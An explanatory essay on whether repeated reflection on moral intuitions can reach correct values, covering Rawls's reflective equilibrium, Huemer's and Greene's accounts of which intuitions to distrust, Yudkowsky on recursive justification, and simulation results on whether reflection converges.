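# Can repeated reflection on moral intuitions lead to correct values?

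## The question and the argument for hope

People often judge an act or an institution right or wrong without inferring this from anything else, and they also distrust some of these judgments. Moral philosophers have turned this habit into a method in which a person starts with the moral judgments they already have, drops or amends those that look suspect, and continues until the rest fit together. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, give the example of an imaginary woman, Oona, who believes that the current economic system of the United States is unjust. When she thinks it over, she loses confidence in this belief, because she may hold it only because she envies the very rich or does not understand how the system works. So she sets the belief aside and goes on thinking about justice without it.

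Oona's envy does not show that the system is just. She gave up her belief that it is unjust because she also judged envy to be a poor guide to justice, and she could question this judgment too. A friend might tell her that resentment is how people at the bottom of an unfair arrangement usually notice that it is unfair. If she agreed, she would have a reason to return to her original belief, and she could then ask why the friend's point persuaded her. This process may never settle, and different people who go through it may not reach the same view. If they do, whether that view is likely to be true is a separate question.

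### Intuitions and considered judgments

A moral intuition is a moral judgment or seeming that a person does not infer from other judgments. In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan (2013) gives the example that when he considers torturing a cat, he judges at once that it would be wrong, without consulting his other beliefs. The same sentence can express an intuition in one person and not in another. "Killing a person is generally wrong" is an intuition for someone who finds it compelling in itself, but not for someone who generalized from a series of cases or deduced it from the principle that whatever God prohibits is wrong. Likewise, Oona's belief about the economy is an intuition only if the injustice strikes her directly, without inference.

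Intuitions can form slowly, since a complicated case, like a complicated painting, can take time to absorb. McMahan allows that they can also be shaped by a religious upbringing or a long commitment to a moral theory. He rejects the old doctrine that they come from an infallible inner eye, because people's intuitions differ, people repudiate some of their own, and some plainly come from prejudice or self-interest. He keeps the weaker claim that at least some intuitions deserve a presumption of trust, which later reflection can overturn.

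A second-order intuition is an intuition about how far to trust another intuition or kind of intuition. McMahan describes people who distrust their own beliefs about abortion before they have thought hard about them. They may suspect that the beliefs come from a religious education they have since rejected, or worry that their feminist sympathies make them insensitive to the status of the fetus. They then look for a related belief they are more confident in, such as the belief that killing a person is far more serious than killing a mouse, and reason from it. Second-order judgments can also cover a whole class of intuitions. McMahan quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who proposed in 1974 to assume that all our intuitive judgments about particular cases probably derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped groups survive. Singer thought that, on that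 assumption, it would be best to forget them all.

A considered judgment is a judgment that a person makes calmly, with adequate information, and holds stably over time. The idea comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, whose first version was much stricter. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, set seven conditions:

- The judge is safe from the consequences of the verdict.
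- The judge does not stand to gain from it.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one.
- The judge has inquired into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to be heard.
- The judge feels certain.
- Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.
- The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

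Rawls added the last condition to avoid circularity, because he wanted to test principles against these judgments. Requiring a real conflict rules out hypothetical cases, including many of the thought experiments that moral philosophers now use. Requiring competent judges to agree means that the starting judgments already reflect some convergence between people before any reflection.

Rawls later relaxed the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, his mature view requires people to have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly, and allows them to discard judgments they make hesitantly. Considered judgments, unlike intuitions, may result from inference, so the two categories overlap but are not the same.

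Each of these conditions is itself a view about which judgments to trust, so people can dispute it just as they dispute a moral verdict. Rawls defended excluding interested parties by pointing out that fear and partiality are recognized obstacles to justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the rule about hesitation imagine a person who is confident in far-right commitments but still feels a faint, unsure pull toward equality and liberty. If this person discards every hesitant judgment, they lose the ones that might have corrected the others.

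### Reflective equilibrium

The method of mutual adjustment entered ethics from logic. Nelson Goodman (1955), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, asked what justifies a deductive inference, and gave the usual answer that it conforms to the rules of deduction. But the rules need justifying too. Goodman thought they are valid because they accord with the inferences people actually make and accept, not because they follow from a self-evident axiom or from the nature of the human mind. People amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman granted that this "looks flagrantly circular" but called the circle virtuous, since the agreement between rules and inferences is "the only justification needed for either." He held that induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, is justified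 in the same way, and that philosophers should stop asking for a guarantee that their predictions will come true.

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, applied the idea to morality. He imagined people in an "original position", choosing principles of justice without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. He tested his description of this position by comparing the principles people would choose in it with convictions he already held. He was confident, for example, that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but he was much less sure about the right distribution of wealth and was ready to let the principles guide him there. When principles and convictions clash, one can either change the description of the original position or give up the conviction. Rawls assumed that going back and forth would eventually make them match, and he called the resulting state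 reflective equilibrium. More generally, a person is in reflective equilibrium when their judgments and principles fit together after mutual adjustment.

Rawls called his firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", meaning that he held them steady for now but might still revise them. In mathematics, a fixed point is an input that a process returns unchanged. Reflection settles if it reaches a moral view that is a fixed point in this second sense, one that further reflection leaves unchanged. Rawls did not claim that reflective equilibrium has this property. He wrote that it "is not necessarily stable", because new cases, or new doubts about the conditions of the choice, may upset it.

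Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, points out that "reflective equilibrium" names a state of affairs, although many writers use it for a technique. He also quotes a later passage of the book, in which Rawls considers a person whose judgments do not quite fit an otherwise appealing theory. Rawls says this person is especially likely to revise those judgments if they find an explanation for the mismatch that undermines their confidence in them. Oona's suspicion of envy is such an explanation.

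Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. A person reaches the narrow version by finding principles that match their existing judgments and smoothing out a few irregularities, which leaves their moral outlook largely unchanged. To reach the wide version, they consider every set of principles to which they might plausibly conform their judgments, together with the relevant philosophical arguments, and their outlook may change radically. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the distinction, defined a narrow equilibrium as a set of considered judgments paired with a set of principles that systematizes them. A wide equilibrium adds a third element, the background theories on which the arguments for the principles depend.

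Kauppinen and Hirvelä give an example of how a background theory can affect which moral principles we accept. Rawls took persons to be fundamentally separate, so that a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued that the boundaries between persons are shallow and not very important. If he is right, a benefit to one person can compensate for a harm to another, much as a later benefit to me can compensate for a harm I suffer now. This favors utilitarian principles. Empirical theories also matter, including those from psychology, economics and evolutionary biology, so a person who seeks a wide equilibrium has to consider theories about where moral judgments come from. Nobody can examine every principle and argument. Rawls compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals and said that this only moved him closer to the ideal.

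Oona's own reflection ends in a small wide equilibrium. She weighs a utilitarian principle, which tells her to maximize total well-being, against a principle close to Rawls's, which combines fair access to social advantage with rules that most benefit the worst off. She initially believes that hard work deserves a reward and that people's economic choices should be respected. She also believes that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility, which seems to undercut both convictions. If she gave them up, she could adopt the utilitarian principle and have a coherent set of beliefs. But she also believes that calm reflection is likely to lead to moral truth, whereas the truths of metaphysics lie beyond human reason. So she trusts her ethics over her metaphysics and settles on the principle close to Rawls's, with some adjustments. She now says that hard work *entitles* people to a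 reward, not that they *deserve* it, and that taxes should pay for education and healthcare instead of a good life for everyone. Her view about which of her beliefs to trust largely decided between the two principles, and with the opposite view she might well have become a utilitarian.

### Two meanings of "correct values"

Coherence is a relation among a person's beliefs, and Rawls once proposed to "bracket the problem of moral truth" and study the moral conceptions that people hold or would hold under suitable conditions. Asking whether reflection leads to correct values requires saying what would make values correct. There are two main answers.

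Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of the attitudes anyone has or would have under ideal conditions. If slavery is wrong in this sense, it would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it after unlimited reflection. Oona's settled view could then be coherent and still false.

Idealizing subjectivism is the view that the attitudes a person would have after ideal reflection determine what is valuable for that person. On this view, Oona can still be wrong about her values today, because she has not finished reflecting and may have reflected badly. But the only standard is the attitudes she would ideally reach, and these may differ from her neighbor's. Richard Brandt gave a related account of moral wrongness, which McMahan quotes: an act is wrong if it would be prohibited by any moral code that all fully rational persons would tend to support for their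 society. Brandt's definition depends on what all such persons would tend to support, whereas idealizing subjectivism depends on each person's own idealized attitudes.

McMahan writes that people searching for deeper moral principles may be "discovering what we antecedently believe" or discovering truths they were unaware of.

### The argument for hope

The case for expecting reflection to reach correct values combines ideas about justification and evolution that people usually discuss separately. The version below is a reconstruction, and no single author necessarily endorses all of it.

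1. Higher-order intuitions can correct lower-order ones, and repeated correction settles.
2. A settled view is evidence of truth if the starting judgments and the standards of correction are better than chance and do not share one bias.
3. Natural selection removed unreliable reasoners, so our basic standards are better than chance.
4. Reasoning that is general enough to be useful also answers questions that selection never rewarded.
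5. Moral questions are among them.

The conclusion is that repeated reflection on moral intuitions can approach correct values.

Premise 1 is that one person's reflection converges on a view that further reflection leaves unchanged. Paul Christiano's *Argument, intuition, and recursion* uses the example of an economist who starts from introductory economics to illustrate how repeated correction might work. By working through many careful arguments, the economist learns to predict their results, such as which assumptions matter most to a simple model's conclusions. The economist uses these better intuitions to build better models, which train the next round of intuitions. Christiano notes that every truth the process uncovers was already implicit in the assumptions of introductory economics. Premise 2 therefore sets a condition on the judgments reflection starts from.

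"Better than chance" is a weak requirement: on a yes-or-no question, a judgment need only be right more often than a coin toss. The clause about a shared bias addresses a different problem. If envy had shaped both Oona's verdict on the economy and her opinion of how far to trust envious people, her second-order judgment would support her first-order one, but that support would not be evidence about justice. Convergence between people, where different people reach the same view through reflection, also matters here because people with different histories may have different biases.

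The remaining premises are about where human standards of reasoning came from and how far they extend. According to premise 3, these standards are fairly reliable because people who reasoned badly about food, danger and one another would on average have left fewer descendants. People can also prove theorems about prime numbers, although selection never favored this ability directly. According to premise 4, the ability is a by-product of selection for reasoning that was useful in daily life. According to premise 5, the same standards also extend to ethics. Evolutionary debunking arguments oppose this premise most directly, since they conclude that moral beliefs lose their justification because selection shaped them regardless of moral truth.

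How much the argument has to show depends on what "correct" means. For a moral realist, "truth" in premise 2 means truth that does not depend on what anyone would think, so human reasoning must be able to discover truths that no human attitude creates. For an idealizing subjectivist, Oona's judgments and standards only have to be a fair guide to what she herself would endorse after ideal reflection, whether or not anyone else would.

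## How intuitions about intuitions correct one another

When Oona set aside her belief about the economy, she used one intuition, that envy is a poor guide to justice, to correct another. Premise 1 of the argument for hope requires that people be able to do this repeatedly, so that they can also correct the intuition about envy, and then whatever led them to correct it. A survey about oil spills and birds illustrates the steps in a simple case.

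### Three orders in one example

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the authorities to put a price on the damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, a method called contingent valuation. The company hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*) asked people in shopping malls what they would pay to prevent the accidental deaths of migratory waterfowl. Different versions of the questionnaire mentioned 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, which is roughly the range of deaths in real spills. The economists assumed that a larger loss makes people worse off, so they should be willing to pay more to prevent it.

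Later writers usually report that the three groups offered nearly the same amount. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation*, write more cautiously that people struggled to express meaningful values for such small changes in a population. They found a similar pattern in a survey about oil-spill response centers, where people offered no more for centers that could handle every spill than for centers that could handle only small ones. Exxon stood to gain from results that discredited the method, but Kevin Boyle, one of the economists on the team, writes in the foreword to the second edition of the 1992 study that the company put no pressure on them.

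The first-order intuition here is a person's immediate sense of how much saving the birds is worth. The amount they name reflects this only roughly, because it also depends on their income. Each group considered only one number of birds, so nobody had to contradict themselves. A person discovers the problem only by answering all three questions and noticing that the answers barely differ.

People who notice that they would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 may have a second-order intuition that a judgment about saving lives deserves little trust if the number of lives hardly affects it. This gives them a reason to revise their offers, but no way to know whether they offered too little for 200,000 birds or too much for 2,000. They might also look for an explanation of their first reaction. Desvousges and colleagues suggest that outrage about oil spills may lead people to give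 the same value to a minor spill as to a major one. If the amounts people offer reflect their outrage, they are a poor measure of what the birds are worth.

The third-order question is how far to trust the intuition about numbers. It is compelling when one imagines people drowning, because each person matters separately. But even 200,000 birds were less than 2 percent of the total population, so someone who cares about the population's survival rather than each bird could reasonably give nearly the same answer three times. The intuition would then be right about drowning people but wrongly extended to waterfowl.

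It can also go too far if we conclude that 200,000 birds are worth a hundred times as much as 2,000, which does not follow from more birds being worth more. If value rose in proportion to number without limit, enough birds would outweigh any human life, a conclusion many people would reject. In *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, Christiano describes "anti-fanaticism" heuristics, which count against letting one consideration matter without limit relative to another. He admits that he cannot state them as a simple principle or support them with a general argument. He has only an intuitive sense of when they apply, and a person needs that kind of sense to answer the third-order question.

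Someone who cares about individual birds might end up valuing 200,000 of them much more than 2,000, though not a hundred times as much. Neither their first reaction nor the simple rule about numbers would have given them this answer. A second-order intuition can be wrong where the first-order one was right, because the order of an intuition describes only what a person uses it for. Other corrections are easier. In one experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, 34 percent of people agreed to pay $1,000 when the survey named that sum, but only 4 percent offered more than $1,000 when the same survey asked for the most they would pay. It is hard to think of a reason why the wording of the question should affect the value of the environment.

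### Training intuitions on longer arguments

Nobody can reason through three orders for every moral judgment. Christiano's essay is about how a person can make the results of slow reasoning available to quick judgment. He has policy and forecasting in mind, where neither proof nor experiment settles most disputes, and ethics is like them in this respect. His procedure has four steps:

1. Break a question into subquestions and answer each by intuition.
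2. Combine the answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Remember that answer, and if it differs from the first intuitive answer, adjust the intuition that produced the first one.
4. Repeat with the adjusted intuitions, on this question or on harder ones.

Christiano thinks that nearly everything important happens when a person adjusts the intuition in step 3, because an intuition affects many questions and a remembered answer helps with only one. Suppose someone thinks through the bird survey and concludes that they had ignored the numbers. They now have a better answer about birds, and they may also become quicker to notice when a large number leaves them unmoved, for example in a news report about a famine. The next time a subquestion involves numbers, they will start from a better intuitive answer.

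His economist, for example, might use a simple textbook model to work out how a steel tariff will affect employment. Once practice has made the economist's guesses good enough, it becomes practical to ask which complications would change the answer, such as obstacles that keep workers from changing jobs. Working through those questions trains another set of guesses. The amount of reasoning behind each guess grows geometrically with each round. If every argument draws on ten subquestions, an intuition from the third round stands in for about a thousand of the original steps.

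Since all of this was already implicit in the textbook assumptions, Christiano does not count the trained intuitions as additional evidence. Anyone who worked through the arguments in full could do without the intuitions. He would rather train intuitions on real outcomes wherever there are enough of them, and he says he has little empirical evidence that the procedure works well.

In ethics, the procedure teaches a person to predict what they would conclude after a longer argument. This corrects a hasty judgment if their other convictions give them reason to reject it. For example, someone who ignores distant strangers but believes that suffering matters wherever it occurs will probably change their mind. But if the longer arguments share the mistake, as they may when a person's convictions give strangers no weight at all, the training only teaches the person to reach it faster.

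### Which intuitions to discount

When the answers to subquestions conflict, a person has to decide which to give up. In Peter Singer's best-known example, someone lets a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid muddying their clothes. Most people think this is seriously wrong, yet they do not think it seriously wrong to keep a few luxuries instead of giving the money to famine relief. Peter Unger argued that people judge the cases differently because the child's suffering is more conspicuous. Since most people also think conspicuousness is morally irrelevant, Singer and Unger give up the lenient judgment about famine relief. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) points out that a skeptic could refuse to choose, because Singer and Unger's conclusion is hard to believe too. On their view, a person who does not give away almost all of their wealth does something morally comparable to murder.

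Huemer is a moral realist who thinks that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from intuition, so he cannot dismiss intuitions as a class. He has to answer an objection from the philosopher Sharon Street, who argues that people assess their evaluative judgments using other evaluative judgments. If most of these judgments are bad, she says, reflection is like "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools."

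Huemer first replies that unreliable judgments can still lead to a reliable conclusion if some of them agree. He imagines a detective who separately questions six witnesses to a robbery. Two give the same license plate number for the getaway car, and the other four give four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can still trust the two who agree, because the odds of two witnesses giving the same wrong number by chance are about one in 145 million. Similarly, if a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, they would tend to fit together, while the rest would generally not fit with them or with one another.

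This reply depends on the errors being random. But Huemer himself says that the main biases push intuitions in particular directions, with evolution pushing them toward whatever helped people reproduce and culture pushing them toward local customs. Errors from the same bias would also tend to be consistent with one another, like the statements of witnesses who agreed on a false number beforehand.

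His second reply, which he considers more important, does not have this problem. He distinguishes two ways to challenge an intuition. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the intuition is false, and in ethics it has to come from other moral intuitions. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the intuition is unreliable, and it can come from ordinary facts. If someone learns that their sense that incest is wrong comes from cultural or biological programming, they have not learned that incest is permissible, but they have less reason to rely on the feeling. So people can use tools from outside ethics, and because each bias has a typical direction, they can look for the intuitions that it would produce. Huemer recommends four rules:

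1. Rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together, not on any single one.
2. Avoid intuitions that few people share, that belong only to one's own culture, or that praise one's own society and condemn others.
3. Distrust intuitions that favor specific behavior which would help people reproduce, especially if they fit badly with other intuitions.
4. Distrust intuitions that favor oneself.

Huemer thinks both specific and general intuitions are prone to error, for different reasons. Intuitions about particular cases are the most open to bias, because people have stronger feelings about them, cultures have rules about them, and evolution is more likely to have shaped attitudes toward offspring or incest than attitudes toward abstract principles. Intuitions about abstract principles are prone to what he calls overgeneralization, in which people judge a principle by the typical cases that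 come to mind and overlook exceptions. For example, it sounds right that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. Now suppose two assassins fire at the same man, and the first bullet to arrive kills him. That shot caused his death, but without it the other bullet would have killed him. Most people give up the principle as soon as they hear this case. Huemer thinks principles of middling generality, such as that adultery is wrong, are prone to both bias and overgeneralization.

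Huemer most trusts what he calls formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without themselves implying that anything is good or bad. One is that if one thing is better than a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also be better than the third. Another is that two things alike in every non-evaluative respect are also morally alike. A third is that adding something valuable to a situation without making anything worse improves it. Huemer finds it implausible that emotion, culture, evolution or self-interest produced these intuitions. He thinks people accept them because they see why they must be true, not because they have surveyed typical cases. As evidence, he notes that people call a proposed counterexample to the first, by the philosopher Stuart Rachels, a paradox, while nobody calls the case of the assassins one. Rachels's example starts with a year of intense ecstasy,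 followed by periods that are each twice as long as the one before but slightly less pleasant, and ends with an immense stretch of barely noticeable pleasure. Each period seems better than the one before, but it is hard to believe that the last is better than the first.

The principle about adding something valuable partly supports the second-order intuition about numbers in the case of the birds. If each bird's life is valuable in itself, it is better to save the same 2,000 birds and 18,000 more, provided that nothing else gets worse. The principle does not determine how much better this is, and it does not apply if only the survival of the population matters.

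Huemer also shows how formal intuitions might overturn a widespread moral conviction. Most people think that some ways of harming one person are wrong even if they produce a slightly greater benefit for someone else. Suppose two actions each harm someone in one of these ways. In the first, Ann loses one unit of well-being and Bob gains two. In the second, Bob loses one and Ann gains two. According to the conviction, each action is wrong. Another of Huemer's formal principles is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. Together, the conviction and the principle imply that it is wrong to perform both actions, even though Ann and Bob would each gain one unit overall. Huemer does not claim that this refutes the conviction, since one could deny the principle, accept that doing both is wrong, or define the harms so that the case cannot arise.

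The principle is doubtful in that simple form. Suppose two drugs are each poisonous alone but together cure a disease. It would be wrong to give a patient either drug alone and right to give both. Few people would find this paradoxical. They would say the principle needs another condition, and Huemer later gives a version on which B must be wrong given that one does A. So an intuition that seemed to follow from the nature of wrongness was also an overgeneralization. His preference for formal intuitions may still be right on the whole, but people have to test formal intuitions against cases, as they would any other intuitions.

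### What the origin of an intuition can tell us

Huemer identifies suspect intuitions mainly by their content. The psychologist Joshua Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, looks instead at how people acquire them. He was replying to the philosopher Peter Railton, who had argued that moral intuitions deserve more credit because they come from sophisticated learning. Greene agrees that they do, but he argues that this learning produces good intuitions only if the examples people learn from resemble the cases where they will use the intuitions, and the feedback matches what they value.

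His account uses a distinction from research on learning. In model-based learning, an animal learns which actions lead to which results, and chooses actions for the results it wants. In model-free learning, it attaches a good or bad feeling directly to an action that had good or bad results before. Researchers have trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed them until they wanted no more. Under some conditions, the rats kept pressing the lever because the action still felt worth doing.

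Greene thinks something similar explains why most people judge that it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people. In ordinary life, violence nearly always has bad consequences and often brings punishment, so people learn to recoil from it. But this thought experiment stipulates that pushing the man has the best consequences available. Greene concludes that the intuition is trustworthy in everyday life but unreliable here, because the case reverses the link between violence and bad consequences that produced the intuition.

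Greene also warns that longer deliberation won't necessarily weed out bad intuitions, which matters for premise 1. People with no understanding of how their intuitions are likely to go wrong may just compromise between good and bad ones, or go with their strongest feeling. He therefore recommends what he calls "double-wide" reflective equilibrium, in which people also take into account what science has found about the processes behind their judgments and principles.

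Greene's explanation of the footbridge case undercuts the intuition only for someone who agrees that the intuition is supposed to track consequences. Someone who thinks it is wrong to use a person as a means could accept all of the psychology and reply that people learned this from experience of violence. Greene favors consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately matter. He grants that it also rests on bare evaluations, such as that happiness is good, but says that these attach to goals instead of particular actions. This protects them from the fault of the lever-pressing rat, but not from every fault. In another of his examples, a rat loves a food that contains a slow poison it cannot detect. He notes that a rat that plans ahead would make the same mistake, because the fault is in what the rat's brain treats as good.

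Huemer and Greene also both think that evolution may have helped to produce the aversion to incest, but they draw different lessons from this. Huemer treats it as a reason to discount the aversion, and thinks that prohibitions on incest between consenting adults are probably prejudice. Greene discusses a fictional brother and sister who sleep together once, using contraception, and come to no harm. He allows that the evolutionary reason for the aversion, the risk of diseased offspring, may not apply to them. But he accepts Railton's point that they took a foolish risk with their relationship, and thinks that the aversion may reflect what human groups have learned about such risks. Knowing where an intuition came from does not show how far to trust it without a view about which origins are good.

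### What supports the highest order?

That view may itself need support. If a person defends a judgment with a second-order intuition, and defends that with a third-order one, someone can always ask what supports the last one. If the series never ends, the person never finishes justifying anything. If it ends, nothing supports the last intuition, and if it circles back, the intuitions support only one another.

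Christiano suggests a practical way to handle circular reasoning, where someone believes X because of Y and Y because of X. They can give each answer a number for the depth of reasoning behind it, lower the number at each step, and use plain intuition when it reaches zero. This keeps the argument from going on forever, but it ends at intuitions that have no further support.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, discusses the problem for factual beliefs in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He asks why anyone should trust Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. He proposes treating this as an ordinary question by asking how well the rule has worked, whether the universe looks like one in which it would work, and whether natural selection could have produced a brain that reasons this way successfully. He has to answer with the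 same brain and methods, because he has no others, and he would have to use them even to decide to trust something else.

Yudkowsky insists that this is different from exempting an assumption from scrutiny. He keeps examining the rule with all his intelligence, even though that intelligence partly depends on the rule, and if the rule fails, he changes it and examines it again. People who lose their religion start to question it while they still believe, rather than first emptying their minds of all beliefs. They notice that their prayers go unanswered or that the creation story makes little sense, and their doubts grow from there.

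One obvious objection is that this would justify any belief that supports itself. Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper that reads "everything on this sheet is true" and "a helium atom weighs 20 grams." The two statements support each other, but there is no plausible account of how writing them down could have given anyone information about the weight of helium. He thinks there is such an account for brains that evolved to learn from experience. In a sequel, *My Kind of Reflection*, he adds that consistency is not special evidence of truth, because someone could draw a map of a city from imagination, copy it four times, and have five maps that agree perfectly. He also says that he has not yet worked out the exact difference between this kind of acceptable reflection and circular logic.

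Yudkowsky's own examples show how much depends on where a person starts. Suppose someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If they believe the urn's maker chose the chance of red at random between 0 and 1, they should give the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. If they believe the urn began with ten balls of each color, they should give it a 7/11 chance, because seven red balls and four white ones remain. Yudkowsky also imagines beings who expect whatever has happened often to become less likely. They keep a rule that has always failed because, by their standards, its past failures are an excellent reason to expect it to work next time.

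Yudkowsky can answer a skeptic who complains that reflection must rest on something nobody may question, because he allows people to question anything. But he does not try to meet the demand for a justification that uses none of the standards in dispute. He says he would be interested in such a justification but does not expect to see one soon, because any argument needs a listener who already reasons in some way, and nobody can explain anything to a rock. Goodman refused a similar demand about induction. Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason not to give up reasoning, but it is not evidence that anyone's standards are reliable, because the beings with the backward rule could give the same reply.

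Other people can at least see that the backward rule fails, because its predictions keep turning out false. Yudkowsky's believers have similar evidence when their prayers go unanswered. Moral standards rarely face such a test. A person who thinks that only their own community matters can check that conviction against all their other convictions and find nothing wrong with it, without making any false predictions.

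## Whether reflection settles, and whether people settle on the same view

Someone who starts out thinking that only their own community matters may settle on that view, while someone who starts out caring about distant strangers may reflect just as carefully and settle on the opposite one. A third person may never settle, because every few months they find an old argument convincing again and return to a position they had given up.

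There are three separate questions here: does one person's reflection stop, could it have stopped somewhere else from the same starting point, and do different people stop in the same place? Premise 1 of the argument for hope requires only that one person's reflection stops. But if a person would have reached a different view by hearing the same arguments in another order, the view they hold is partly an accident. A comment in the forum thread *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* raises the worry that a single person might have several possible end points, or none if their conclusions keep changing as they revisit old arguments.

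Philosophers have begun to write computer models of reflection that they can run thousands of times, because they can't let a person reflect to the end, wipe their memory and start them again.

### A model in which reflection always stops

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, modeled the back-and-forth between judgments and principles that Goodman and Rawls described. Their model has a fixed list of sentences about some topic and their negations, with the logical relations among them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. The person's theory is a consistent set of sentences from the list that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The simulated person starts with some commitments, looks for the best theory given those commitments, and then looks for the best commitments given that theory. They repeat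 the two steps until neither changes anything.

Three scores, each between 0 and 1, determine what counts as best:

- **Account** is how closely the theory matches the commitments. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply carries a penalty of 1. An implication that the person has not accepted carries a penalty of 0.3.
- **Systematicity** is higher for theories with few principles and many implications. A theory with only one principle gets the full score.
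- **Faithfulness** is how far the person has kept their starting commitments. Dropping or denying one lowers the score, but adding new ones does not.

To get the score for account, one divides the total penalty by the number of sentences (counting a sentence and its negation as one), squares the result and subtracts it from 1. The first mismatch therefore costs little and each further one costs more. The overall score is a weighted sum:

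Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example. Someone believes that a judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. They also believe that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, but must not shove a man in front of it to save the five. The example also includes a general principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the verdicts about the judge and the shove but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person adopts the principle and concludes that the bystander may not divert the trolley, because a single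 principle that fits two of the three verdicts scores better than three separate principles that fit them all.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always ends. At each step the person moves to the highest-scoring option, but keeps their current position if it ties for the best. Every change therefore raises their score, so they can never return to a state they have left. Since a finite list of sentences allows only finitely many states, they must eventually reach one where they make no further changes, called a fixed point.

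The proof assumes that the list never grows and the weights never change. But Rawls thought that new cases could upset an equilibrium, and people can change their minds about the weights, which express how far they trust their starting judgments when a simple theory conflicts with them.

The trolley example can be worked out by hand, and it shows that changing the weights partway through reflection can change where a person ends up. With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the person keeps all three verdicts as separate principles, comes to deny the general principle because it conflicts with one of them, and stops there. If they later value simplicity more and switch to the weights Freivogel used, they still don't adopt the general principle, because it now contradicts two of their commitments instead of one. They keep the verdict that the bystander may divert the trolley and drop the other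 two. Someone who had used Freivogel's weights from the start would have rejected that verdict and kept the other two. If a person keeps changing the weights, the proof no longer guarantees that they stop, because a revision to their commitments that raises the score under one set of weights may lower it under another.

A person who has stopped revising also may not have the best view available by their own standards. With the weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the person in the example stops at a score of 0.95. They would score 0.99 if they adopted the general principle and gave up the verdict about diverting. They don't make both changes because they revise either the theory or the commitments at each step, and either change alone would lower the score.

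This kind of trap was not common in the simulations. Beisbart and colleagues used a list of seven sentences and first tried 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95 percent of these runs, the person stopped at a state with the highest possible score. When they instead varied the weights at random 500 times, the figure was 88 percent. They also define a stricter standard, full equilibrium, which also requires that the theory imply all of the commitments and nothing else. About 71 percent of the runs in the first set met this standard, and about 57 percent in the second.

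### One starting point and two endings

In one example from the same model, a person could have ended up with either of two opposite views. The person starts with five commitments, numbered 1 to 5, none of which implies another. Principle P implies 1, 2 and 3 and contradicts 4, while principle Q implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 2. P and Q are inconsistent with each other, but they fit the starting commitments equally well.

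At the first step, two theories tie for the best score. One consists of Q and commitment 1, and the other consists of P and commitment 5. The model breaks the tie at random. If it picks Q and commitment 1, the person accepts everything that follows from that theory, including the denial of 2. The theory would be simpler without commitment 1, so they stop treating it as a principle. Nothing in the theory then supports it, so they give it up altogether and finish with Q alone. If the model picks the other theory, they finish with P alone.

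Both endings are full equilibria with the same score. Two people could begin with the same commitments and standards, make no mistakes, and end up contradicting each other about 2 and 4. Oona's choice of principle depended on which of her beliefs she trusted more, but these two people would not differ even in that.

Freivogel tried to find out how often this happens by running simulations. He generated 13,000 sets of random logical relations among seven sentences and paired each with two random sets of starting commitments, for 26,000 starting points. The simulated person could reach at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of them, and exactly one from 10,440 of those (77 percent). The 77 percent figure excludes the nearly half of starting points that led to no full equilibrium, because Freivogel wanted to know whether people could diverge even when the method had gone as well as possible.

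He expects unique outcomes to be less common in real life. A philosopher who used reflective equilibrium to assess a precautionary principle had to track well over a hundred elements, and a longer list leaves more room for ties. But real people rarely find two options exactly equal. In Finnur Dellsén's model, people have degrees of confidence in propositions, and a person in reflective equilibrium accepts whatever follows from the comprehensive theory that those degrees support best (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025, *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application*). Someone slightly more confident in P than in Q would not need to toss a coin. However, another person might be slightly more confident in Q, and Dellsén describes only the state of equilibrium, not how anyone reaches it.

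### Different starting points in the same model

Freivogel also compared people who start from different commitments. In 2,444 pairs, each person could reach exactly one full equilibrium. The two people reached the same one in 648 of those pairs, or 27 percent. He calls this rate respectable given that he chose the starting commitments at random, but he expects larger groups to agree less often.

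Complete agreement is a demanding standard, so he also tested whether two views were compatible, meaning that a person could accept everything in both without contradiction. Of the pairs he examined, 7 percent were compatible at the start and 31 percent were at the end. However, 17 percent of the pairs that began compatible became incompatible through reflection.
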